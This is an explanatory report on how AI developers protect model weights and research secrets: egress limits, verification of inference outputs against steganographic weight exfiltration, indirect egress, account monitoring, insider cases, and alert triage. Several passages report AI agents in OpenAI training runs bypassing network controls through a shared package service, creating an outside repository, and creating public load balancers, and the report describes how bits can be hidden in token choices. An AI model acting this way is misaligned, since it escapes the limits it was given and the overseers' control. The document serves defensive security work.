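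A limit on outbound speed gives the security team time to find an intruder, so its benefit depends on how quickly they do. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would have about 76 gigabytes of a one-terabyte model after a week. That is 7.6 per cent of the model, which is normally not enough to run it. If nobody discovered the theft, the thief would have the whole model after 93 days. Even then, the delay would have some value, because the model may be out of date.

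Limits on outbound traffic give less protection if a thief compresses the model first, since an imperfect copy can still be useful. Engineers routinely compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which makes them cheaper to run but usually lowers their quality somewhat. The limits also give less protection to smaller models, some of which may be commercially valuable or dangerous.

The most serious weakness of limits on outbound traffic is that an attacker can use many routes in parallel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own limit of 1 megabit per second, a full terabyte of weights would leave in about 13 minutes. A useful limit therefore has to apply to the total across all servers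 and routes, which requires the developer to know every route.

No practical limit on outbound traffic is low enough to protect small secrets. The four kilobytes of cloud keys in the laptop example would take about 0.03 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second, and a written description of a training method is not much larger.

### Anthropic's egress limits

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Anthropic described many of its other new measures as established practice at security-conscious organisations, but called these controls more unusual and experimental.

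Anthropic expects to lower its limits on outbound traffic over time, until an intruder would find it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, even after compromising many of its other systems. According to its announcement of the protections, security systems can also block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The controls are a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic thinks these may eventually be necessary for weights.

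Anthropic reported that setting limits on outbound traffic required its staff to work out what data was leaving the company's internal systems and how. It said this work improved detection and response even without lower limits. That is plausible, since an inventory of legitimate transfers makes an illegitimate one easier to recognise whatever the limit is.

The protection against theft is harder to assess because Anthropic did not publish the limits. Lowering a limit from 100 megabits per second to 1 would lengthen a theft from less than a day to three months. The August 2026 Risk Report still lists egress bandwidth limits among its weight-security controls, according to ai.rud.is, but that does not show whether Anthropic has tightened them. They may also be among the six controls with redacted caveats.

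The same report warns that Anthropic is adding computing capacity at providers whose security is not equally mature. Each new provider brings another network whose outbound routes the company has to find and limit.

### Weights hidden in a model's answers

Strict limits are hardest to apply to inference servers, which have to send answers to customers all day. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows only about 11 gigabytes a day, whereas Rinberg and colleagues say that inference providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out of their data centres. A thief who controlled a server could hide stolen data in that traffic.

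Steganography is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material. A language model writes one token at a time, and often several would fit equally well. If "big" and "large" were both natural next words, a compromised server could choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would recover the bits from normal prose. Filters for long strings of numbers or improbable text would miss a careful version of this, because each word is plausible.

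Rinberg and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the inference server and everything it sends, while an outside accomplice controls the prompts and settings. They also assume that the developer has an uncompromised second server, logs that nobody can alter, and a secret way to choose which answers to check. Their defence does not cover theft by other routes, such as stolen hardware, an employee's laptop or signals in the timing of answers.

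A server picks among plausible tokens using pseudorandom numbers computed from a starting value called the seed. A second server with the same model, prompt, settings and seed should pick the same tokens. The defence uses this by having the developer log each seed and answer, rerun a random sample on the second server and look for differences.

Honest servers sometimes produce different outputs too. Chips round numbers as they add them, so adding them in another order changes the result slightly, and the order can depend on how many requests a server is handling. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the server picks. In the team's experiments, about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way.

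The checker therefore estimates the probability that an honest server would have produced each token with that seed, and accepts the token if the estimate is above a threshold. When the checker would accept *k* tokens at some point in an answer, the thief can send at most log₂ *k* bits there without triggering it. One acceptable token allows zero bits, two allow one, and eight allow three. Adding these limits across an answer gives an upper bound on the leak, whatever encoding the thief uses.

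The checker applies a second test to tokens below the threshold, labeling them "suspicious" if they are among the model's highest-scoring choices and "dangerous" if they are not. This distinction reduces false alarms, and a thief who stays within the "suspicious" class still has only a few choices per token.

The team tested four open-weight models on 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, the method cut the information a thief could send by more than 99.5 per cent, making theft more than 200 times slower. The team estimates that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. The calculation gives an upper limit on how much a thief could send, and a real attacker might manage less. But it assumes that the weights can't be compressed,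 so a thief willing to accept a less exact copy would need fewer days.

The paper's abstract gives a false alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 per cent, but its introduction gives 10⁻² per cent, which is a hundred times lower. The design of the classifier suggests that the rate applies to individual tokens. If so, and if errors are independent, about 5 per cent of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at the lower rate, and more than 99 per cent would at the higher one.

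Checking answers takes less compute than producing them, because the second server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token, and it needs to check only a sample. A service that sent a terabyte of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages would send 500 million messages. If 1 per cent of them carried stolen data, a check of one message in 5,000 would include an average of 1,000 of those each day.

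### Adding up weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues left it to security teams to decide how many odd tokens should trigger an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a rule that combines evidence from many answers. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers.

The rule distinguishes mismatches in near-ties, which rounding can explain, from mismatches where one token had a clear lead. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of the second type. It then starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies the score after every answer by

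1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls how strongly one answer moves the score. If q is 10 per cent, the highest permitted value of λ is 5. At that value, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. If honest answers contain mismatches exactly 10 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Honest traffic therefore does not tend to raise the score, but a persistent excess of mismatches does.

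The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a clear lead, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. By a theorem about processes of this kind, honest traffic has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for errors in measuring the honest rates brings the maximum chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. This limit applies to each stream of answers, so a developer who monitored 1,000 servers separately could expect up to ten false alarms.

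The team simulated two attackers. The weaker one does not know the seed, so many of its changes fall where rounding cannot explain them. The stronger one knows the seed and can limit its changes to near-ties, which makes it slower but harder to detect. The table shows results for 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers per model, with the stronger attacker at the fastest rate tested.

| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before alarm | Stronger attacker: bits per token | Stronger attacker: streams with an alarm |
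|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

The method detected the weaker attacker in every stream and raised no false alarms. It failed against the stronger attacker only on the two mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parts for each token. These models' honest answers contained more mismatches where one token had a clear lead, which helped the attacker hide. Four models are too few to show that the mixture-of-experts design is responsible.

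At 0.03 bits per token, the undetected attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B would need roughly 260 trillion tokens to send a terabyte. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, the length of a few dozen ordinary answers. The method can therefore make it impractical to steal a complete large model this way, but it does not protect the passwords and keys on the same server.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried the 2025 classifier as an alarm that went off at the first "dangerous" token. It flagged nearly every honest stream and never detected the weaker attacker. These results are a good reason not to use the classifier that way, but they do not refute the earlier ceiling on leakage, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed this alarm rule.

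The 1 per cent guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and serving software remain similar to those used for calibration. In a commercial service all three change often, so operators would have to recalibrate regularly. Both teams experimented on open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the transfer calculation.

### Routes through shared services

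The containers in OpenAI's hacking evaluations had no direct internet access, but the shared package service did, and agents found ways to make it send requests for them. Security staff call this indirect, or transitive, egress.

On July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service. A firewall rule that bars containers from contacting the internet covers only the direct connection, while a container's actual isolation also depends on every indirect route through other services. To find those routes, a security team has to list each service a container can reach and each system those services can reach, then check whether a request can pass from one to the next.

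Indirect egress also complicates detection, because the traffic crossing the border comes from a service that has good reason to contact the outside world. To find the container behind a request, an analyst has to match the border records with the service's own logs. When many runs log in with the same credential, as they did at OpenAI, those logs may not show which run made the request.

The volume of outgoing data would have been a poor warning sign, because the agents were mainly looking for answers to bring back. One used the package service to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account at Hugging Face. This traffic was outbound for Hugging Face but inbound for OpenAI, so a limit on outgoing weights at OpenAI would not have stopped it.

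OpenAI also ran a web cache that gave some research tasks centrally controlled access to internet content. In May, agents in an unrelated training run used it to send write requests and create a repository on Hugging Face. A service that staff think of as a way to read the web can therefore also be used to send data out, unless its rules distinguish reading from sending.

The incidents Anthropic reported on July 30 had a simpler cause, a misconfiguration in the outside company's test environment. A developer can check for both problems by trying to send harmless data out of the environment before an evaluation starts, but the check has to cover routes through shared services as well as the direct connection.

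### OpenAI's network changes

On July 20, OpenAI denied all outbound network access to the affected research workloads as an initial measure. It later removed the package service from that environment. In August, it described a more permanent design that allows some access.

Under this design, research clusters can contact only a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. The restrictions also cover indirect routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk or untrusted workloads are not allowed to reach the internet directly or indirectly, though they can use a cached internet service when a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads get access to that service, including live pages, only case by case.

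The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each have their own controls on the same traffic, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face a second barrier. Network gateways and independent firewalls enforce the rules, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI had a specific reason for this last measure. During the July intrusion, agents that had gained control of part of its cloud environment created public load balancers, which pass internet traffic to internal machines, potentially exposing some of its research infrastructure.

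OpenAI is also adding intrusion detection, exfiltration detection and volumetric detection to the approved connections. Volumetric detection normally measures how much data is sent and raises an alert when the amount is unusual. Exfiltration detection is broader and can include checks of the content, destination and pattern of transfers. The company has not published its thresholds or said how it will combine these alerts.

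The design addresses the July failures more directly than a lower bandwidth limit would, because it includes supporting services in the boundary. OpenAI listed the measures as "changes made" but described several as still in progress and gave no completion date. At least one route was still open in September 2026, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on name lookups.

### The cost to research

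Researchers need outside access because a coding task may depend on a package missing from the container, and an agent cannot learn to browse without web pages. For this reason, OpenAI varied its network rules by workload before the incident.

A developer can copy approved packages into a read-only store and update it on a schedule. This makes experiments easier to repeat, and the store needs no live internet connection. However, researchers have to wait for new packages, and security fixes may arrive late unless someone handles them separately. Saved web pages work for reading tasks but not for tasks that involve logging in, submitting a form or following current events. Giving each run its own package service would stop runs from sharing files through a shared one, but it would take more machines and administration.

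Cutting off access can also change how agents behave. On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it relied on Google Drive links and the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to compromise the package service, one of the few tools it had. The probing that OpenAI later found in its training runs was especially common when the tools or internet access the models expected were missing or broken. A developer that tightens its network rules therefore also has to find and repair the tasks that depended on the old rules.

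## Watching accounts and access to model weights

Security teams use account records, which link each login, command and file to a user or a program, to find out who moved data and whether they had permission. Network records can show that a terabyte left a storage server, but they seldom show either. Account records are most useful against outsiders with a stolen login and employees who misuse their own.

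### Why a valid login may trigger no alarm

A system usually checks two things before it lets someone open a file. Authentication tests whether the user holds the right credentials, such as a password and a code from a phone. Authorisation tests whether the account has permission to open that file. A thief with a stolen login token passes both checks, and so does a dishonest employee.

Neither of them needs malware. In the hypothetical stolen-token case, the thief could read the research weights with the cloud provider's own command-line tool. An EDR sensor would record a familiar program running under the engineer's account, and a rule blocking that program would also stop the engineer from using it.

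A thief using a stolen account may connect from a new place or machine, which can reveal the theft. An employee misusing her own account can open files she is authorized to open, on her own laptop, at her own desk and during normal hours. Logs don't record her purpose, so the security team has to infer it from actions that her job doesn't explain.

### Signals in account records

The simplest signal is a login from an unfamiliar place or device. Software can also calculate whether one person could have made two logins. For example, nobody could log in from both San Francisco and Beijing within an hour, because the cities are about 9,500 kilometres apart. Such alerts are often false, because a virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another city. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, Google's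 systems also raised an "Impossible Location Signal" if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while the employee's account connected from another.

New privileges are another warning sign. An account might join the group allowed to read weights, or create an access key that keeps working after its owner logs out. Many such changes are legitimate, so a useful rule checks whether the employee's manager requested them. Employees who move between teams often keep their old rights, which gives a thief who takes over their account more access and makes unusual activity look normal.

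Cloud services receive commands as calls to an application programming interface (API) and can log which account made each call. Researchers mostly use their accounts to start jobs and read data. If an account is used to list every storage area, look up other accounts' permissions or switch off logging, someone may be exploring the system with a stolen credential. OpenAI's alert of July 19 also concerned unusual calls.

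Bulk downloads are easy to measure, but people starting a new project also download a lot at once. The same download is more suspicious from someone who has just resigned.

Weight files allow a more precise test, because most reads come from automated jobs. A scheduler, the software that assigns work to a cluster's machines, can list each job's owner and the model it needs. The file store can separately log which account read which checkpoint, and from which machine. The security team can then compare the two lists to check that every read has a matching job. If a researcher's account reads a full checkpoint and the scheduler has no job for it, that read should trigger an alert, even if the account has permission and no data has left the network. A thief who can start jobs could pass this test, so the team also has to check who approved the job and whether it fits the owner's project.

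An AI developer may have no record of who read its model weights. Amazon's and Google's cloud services log administrative changes by default, but customers usually have to turn on logs of individual file reads and pay to store them.

AI agents make these signals harder to interpret. An agent working under a researcher's login may read thousands of files overnight as part of its assignment. If the developer gives each agent its own account, linked to a task and a responsible employee, analysts can compare the agent's actions with the task instead of the employee's habits. They can also suspend the agent without locking out the employee.

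### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural baseline describes what an account normally does. Suppose an engineer opens an average of 20 design documents a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 5. If she opens 60 one day, the count is (60 − 20) / 5 = 8 standard deviations above her average. Random variation alone would produce such a count extremely rarely, but deadlines and new projects also cause bursts of activity. Monitoring software therefore often compares her with colleagues in the same role. If everyone on her team opened 60 documents that day, the most likely explanation is their work.

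A daily comparison can miss small amounts taken over a long time. One remedy is a running score of the files an employee sends to outside accounts:

score today = max(0, score yesterday + files sent today − allowance)

A running score can add up the sensitive files an employee sends each day, minus a daily allowance. With an allowance of 1, an employee who sends three files a day raises the score by 2 a day and reaches a threshold of 20 on the tenth day. An alarm set at 20 files in a single day would never go off. The running score works only if the software recognises the files as sensitive.

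### Data-loss prevention

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software tries to recognise sensitive material when someone sends it somewhere the company does not allow. It can run on a laptop, in an inspecting proxy or in a cloud storage service. It may look for a "confidential" label or a pattern such as the format of an access key. It can also compare a file with fingerprints, or hashes, of known secrets. A hash of the whole file matches only an exact copy, while hashes of short passages can still match if someone copies a few pages. After a match, the software can block the transfer, ask the employee for a reason or record the event.

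A hash can identify a file of model weights only if the file is unchanged, since a compressed copy has a different hash. The size of the transfer and the storage location it came from are often better clues. Data loss prevention (DLP) software works less well for ideas, because a researcher can describe a training method in her own words, leaving no text for the software to match. Strict rules also produce false alarms, because researchers have good reasons to share code and drafts with outside collaborators.

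### Approval by two people

Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In a typical system, an engineer requests access, stating the model, the reason and the time needed. If a second authorised person approves the request, the system issues a credential that opens only that model and expires after a few hours.

When a second person must approve each request for temporary access to model weights, one dishonest employee or one stolen account is no longer enough to obtain them. The approvals also create a record that analysts can compare with the file store's log. If an account reads weights without an approved request, reads a different model from the one approved, or continues after the time has run out, that is a strong warning sign. Temporary approvals also reduce the number of insiders with standing access, whom Anthropic's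 protections do not cover.

Two-person approval has several weaknesses. Someone who reviews dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading them, and two employees can conspire. On-call engineers often need an emergency route that skips the second approval, so somebody has to review every use afterwards. Administrators who run the approval system could change its rules, unless those changes also need a second person's approval. Inference servers load weights automatically whenever they restart, so the developer has to require approval for changes to the code and settings that permit the loading.

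### The Linwei Ding case at Google

Google already had many of these defences when Ding stole its designs for AI data centres. The Department of Justice lists a DLP system, two-factor logins, logs of uploads to storage services, and a database of badge and login records that both software and analysts reviewed. Google had restricted the designs to employees whose work required them. Ding, hired in 2019, had access because he wrote software for the data centres.

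He took trade secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train and run models, rather than model weights. They covered its specialised AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged that he took more than 500 confidential files, and the 2025 version raised the number to more than 1,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages.

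Prosecutors said this series of uploads to Ding's personal cloud account ran from May 21, 2022, to May 2, 2023. A thousand files over that period averages about three a day. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

Google did not notice the uploads at the time, and the indictment attributes this partly to the way Ding copied the material. Google's logs recorded his network activity, and investigators later found the uploads there, so Google had evidence of the theft but did not recognise it.

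Google first became suspicious after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator on December 8 that he had uploaded them because he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Trial evidence showed that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download came after he signed the statement.

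On about December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history. The search revealed the year of uploads, 19 months after the first one. The older records were presumably already available on December 8, so a full search then could have exposed the main theft three weeks earlier.

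Investigators also found from camera footage that badge records had falsely placed Ding at his US office on three days that December. The Impossible Location Signal should detect this kind of mismatch, but prosecutors did not say whether it had gone off. Google told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Mint republished as *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*, that its controls had made it possible to catch thieves. That is true of the December upload, but Google found the much larger theft only after learning about the conference.

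In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government or its agents. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August, but the theft convictions remained. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, during the main period of theft, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*, the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, and Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

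Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's forum

In early 2023, an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the intruder took details about the design of the company's technologies from posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. A log of access to model weights would therefore not have recorded the theft.

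OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. The public learned of it only on July 4, 2024, when the New York Times reported it. Hollingworth (2024) notes in *2023 OpenAI hack revealed* that the account depends on two people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI has not published how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted or how the breach was discovered.

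OpenAI's executives did not report the breach to the FBI or other law enforcement. According to Fortune (2024), they believed that the hacker had no connection to a foreign government. Hollingworth adds that they saw no need for a report because the hacker had not breached the systems that host the company's AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo warning about the company's security. Staff worried that a future theft could harm national security.

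The executives may have been right about the hacker, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI has published no evidence. The FBI could also have helped test their belief by comparing the intrusion with cases at other companies. The intruder did not reach the model systems, but that is a weaker reason for silence, because descriptions of how a model works can be valuable even without the weights.

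### Allegations from 2025 and 2026

In the most recent case, OpenAI's security staff found a hidden audio recorder on September 30, 2026, in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Federal prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with illegally intercepting conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), their complaint alleges that he had no authority to enter the room and had asked an internal tool where company leaders met.

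The conference room had no camera at first. AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that other cameras had recorded the engineer nearby about six times in September, and that a newly installed one filmed him checking behind the television where the recorder had been. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* reports that OpenAI believes someone installed the device around September 28, which would mean the company found it in about two days.

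OpenAI says its models helped identify the employee, though it has not explained how much they contributed beyond the camera footage and tool records. The company found no files on the device's memory card and reports no sign that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. His lawyer disputes the public account of his client and points out that prosecutors have not charged him with acting as a foreign agent. He must remain in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*, though no court has found him guilty.

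Other allegations come from two lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI. One accused a former engineer of stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot before joining a competitor. The other accused OpenAI of obtaining training methods for Grok 4 that the engineer had allegedly disclosed in a recruiting presentation. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* reports that a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew it was receiving trade secrets, or that it had done more than passively receive them. The ruling did not decide whether the engineer took anything.

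In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, alleging that one of them, an engineer, kept a company laptop after he left and used it to download confidential files. If that is true, fully closing his access on his last day would have been more useful than any behavioural baseline. On October 14, OpenAI alleged in the same litigation that one of its own former employees gave Apple files about an unreleased AI product (Berg 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Both companies' claims are untested.

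### Comparing the cases

| Case | Entry | Asset | First signal | Time to discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Employee's authorised access | Designs for AI chips and data centres | Upload from China in December 2023 | 18 months to the first signal, 19 to the main theft | Theft convictions and prison sentence; appeal pending |
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Outside intruder; method not public | Posts about AI technologies | Not public | Not public | Staff told in April 2023; no report to law enforcement |
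| OpenAI recorder, 2026 (alleged) | Employee in a room he had no authority to enter | Executives' conversations | Staff found the device | About two days | Criminal charge; no verdict |
| xAI engineer (alleged) | Employee's own access | Training methods for Grok 4 | Not established | Not established | Suit against OpenAI dismissed; theft claim undecided |

Two of these cases concern insiders' access to secrets, one concerns an outsider's access to discussions, and one concerns an alleged attempt to record speech. None is a known theft of frontier weights. They show that a developer can lose valuable information without anyone accessing the weights, but they provide little evidence of how well companies protect the weights.

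The cases in the table are also a biased sample, because each one had to be discovered and then become public. The forum breach might still be secret if two people had not spoken to a reporter. Thefts that nobody has noticed are missing, which probably makes the typical time to discovery look shorter than it is. Prosecutors tend to choose cases they can prove, and companies sue when they expect to gain something, often from a competitor that hired their staff.

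Mint reports about 1,500 federal trade-secret cases in the United States in 2025, up 20 per cent on the previous year. This total doesn't show how often AI developers' secrets are stolen, because it covers every industry and could rise with more theft, better detection or a greater willingness to sue.

### Objections to monitoring staff

Account monitoring collects information about honest employees too. Login records can reveal where people live and travel, and a proxy that inspects traffic may expose messages to a doctor or a lawyer. Employers can reduce this intrusion by collecting less, deleting records sooner and keeping names separate from activity records until an alert justifies an investigation. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romanian courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his messages. It said courts should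 consider whether the employee had prior notice, how far the monitoring went and whether less intrusive methods were available.

An employee at an AI developer who wants to report a danger to a regulator may open unfamiliar documents and copy them, which looks much like theft. Aschenbrenner's case shows how quickly trust can break down. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, and he said the company had accused him of leaking information and that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him because of his security concerns. A company can offer a protected reporting channel and bar managers from searching the monitoring data themselves, but employees have to believe that it follows those rules.

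Monitoring can also turn into suspicion of people from certain countries. The lawyer for the engineer in the recorder case has asked the public not to draw conclusions from the fact that his client is Saudi. Ding's case is also a reason for caution, because the jury convicted him of espionage and the judge later found the evidence insufficient. Security teams can apply the same rules to everyone with the same access, but travel restrictions like those Google used will still affect some employees more than others.

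Researchers also object that restrictions slow work that depends on open discussion. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that "those open environments will become more constrained." Developers could concentrate the strictest monitoring on weights, which few people need to handle directly, and leave ordinary research more open. This is a good compromise for weights, but it would not have stopped Ding, who took design documents he was entitled to read.

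## From raw signals to an alert someone acts on

Google's logs held records of Ding's uploads for up to 19 months before investigators searched them. Any monitoring system can fail this way, because a record has no effect until someone reads it and realises what it means. Software therefore has to reduce millions of records a day to as many alerts as people have time to investigate. Hugging Face's software raised alerts during the July 2026 intrusion but did not page the on-call staff.

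### From a record to a page

Machines, network equipment and cloud services send their records to the SIEM in different formats. One product may identify a user by email address and another by number, and their timestamps may use different time zones. The SIEM converts the records to a common set of fields, a step called normalisation. It then adds facts from other lists, such as who owns a machine and whether an account can open model weights. Without these steps, a rule could not connect a strange program on an engineer's laptop with a login to a server under her account.

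Detection rules then search the prepared records. A simple rule matches one event, such as a program reading the browser's stored logins. A threshold rule counts events, for example 50 failed logins in five minutes. A correlation rule looks for several different events that share an account, machine or credential within a set period. That period has to be long enough to include the intruder's separate steps. In the invented case of the stolen token, more than a day passed between the malware and the thief's login, so a rule that covered one hour would not have connected the two. A longer period takes more computing power and matches more unrelated events by coincidence.

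Each match creates an alert. The SIEM usually merges duplicates and gives each alert a severity rating. Merging keeps one faulty script on 500 machines from filling the queue. The rating combines the chance that the alert is real with the harm an intruder could do. Some teams calculate it by adding points. Suppose an account gets 15 points when an unfamiliar program reads its owner's stored logins, 20 for a login from an unknown network and 10 for a connection between two machines that have never communicated. The thief's activity would bring the engineer's account to 45. If the system pages someone only at 60 or above, the alert waits in the queue. But a team might multiply the score by 1.5 for accounts that can open a store of research weights, as the engineer's can. The score would then be 67.5, and the analyst on duty would receive a page, an automatic call or message that she has to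 acknowledge.

The analyst's first examination of an alert is called triage. She checks whether the activity has an innocent explanation, then closes the alert, collects more evidence or declares an incident.

An alert can get lost at any of these steps. OpenNMS (2026) describes systems that collect the right data but have no threshold to turn it into an alarm. In other cases, the alarm goes to a console nobody watches, an overfull mailbox, or a chat channel that staff muted during an earlier flood of alerts. OpenNMS sells network monitoring software, but a company can check for these faults with the tools it already has.

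### Why most alerts are false

Intruders account for a tiny share of what a company's machines record. Suppose that a developer collects 10 million events a day and that 10 of them are malicious. A detector flags 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it produces:

- true alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false alerts: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

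Only about one alert in 1,000 is real, even though the detector is wrong about so few events. This is the base-rate problem. The share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

precision = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that the detector flags), and *m* is the share of events that are malicious, one in a million in this example. Because *m* is so small, the false-positive rate largely determines the precision. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would remove 9,000 false alerts every day. To reach 90 per cent precision, the detector could raise only 1.1 false alerts a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9 million.

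Elastic estimates that investigating an alert manually takes 30 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 alerts a day would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour shifts. Analysts with that many alerts skim them, mute the noisiest rules or stop trusting the alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue.

A detector can miss many single events and still catch most intruders, because most intruders leave more than one trace. If all ten malicious events came from one intruder, and a detector had an independent 50 per cent chance of flagging each, it would miss all ten in only about one intrusion in 1,000. A team can therefore accept a less sensitive detector in return for fewer false alerts. This doesn't work for very short attacks. The malicious charting package in the earlier example read the cloud keys and sent them away within two seconds, which left only a few events to detect.

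### Combining weak signals

Correlating signals can reduce false alerts much further than adjusting a single rule. Suppose a system watches each computer for three signals: an unfamiliar program, a login from an unknown network, and a connection to a machine the computer has never contacted. On any day, each signal appears on 1 per cent of 10,000 healthy machines and has an 80 per cent chance of appearing on a compromised one. If the signals are independent, all three coincide on 10,000 × 0.01³ = 0.01 healthy machines a day, or one every 100 days. A compromised machine shows all three with a probability of 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

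| Rule | Healthy machines flagged per day | Chance of flagging a compromised machine |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen signal | 100 | 80% |
| Any of the three | 297 | 99% |
| At least two | 3 | 90% |
| All three | 0.01 | 51% |

Requiring all three signals almost eliminates false alerts but misses about half of the compromised machines. Requiring two is a better choice for most teams. It catches 90 per cent of compromised machines and produces three false alerts a day, which would take an analyst about an hour and a half at Elastic's figure of 30 minutes each.

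The calculation fails if the signals have a common cause. Suppose that each day a new version of an internal tool sets off all three signals on ten healthy machines, because it is unfamiliar, logs in from a new address and contacts a new server. Each signal can still appear on 1 per cent of machines overall, but the strictest rule produces ten false alerts a day instead of 0.01. The effect can be larger on a training cluster, where one new job may start the same program on thousands of nodes at once. A team can avoid the error by counting how often the signals occurred together in past records instead of multiplying their separate rates. It can also make its rules account for scheduled releases and jobs.

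Dependence between signals can also hide a compromised machine. If all three signals come from one endpoint sensor and the intruder disables it, none of them will appear. Signals from an endpoint sensor, a network device and a cloud service are less likely to all disappear at once.

Counting signals per machine also works poorly against AI agents, which may carry out each step from a different short-lived container. No single machine then shows enough signals to trigger the rule. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends correlating activity across agents, identities and systems. For example, a rule might add up the signals from every machine where the same credential appeared.

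The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists parallel execution and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. A single account performing hundreds of actions at once would be strange at most companies. An AI developer's own agents do this routinely, so its detection rules also need records that link each agent to an account and a task.

### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

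Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security telemetry. Correlating those signals flagged the compromise, so Hugging Face had begun to respond before OpenAI contacted it on July 20.

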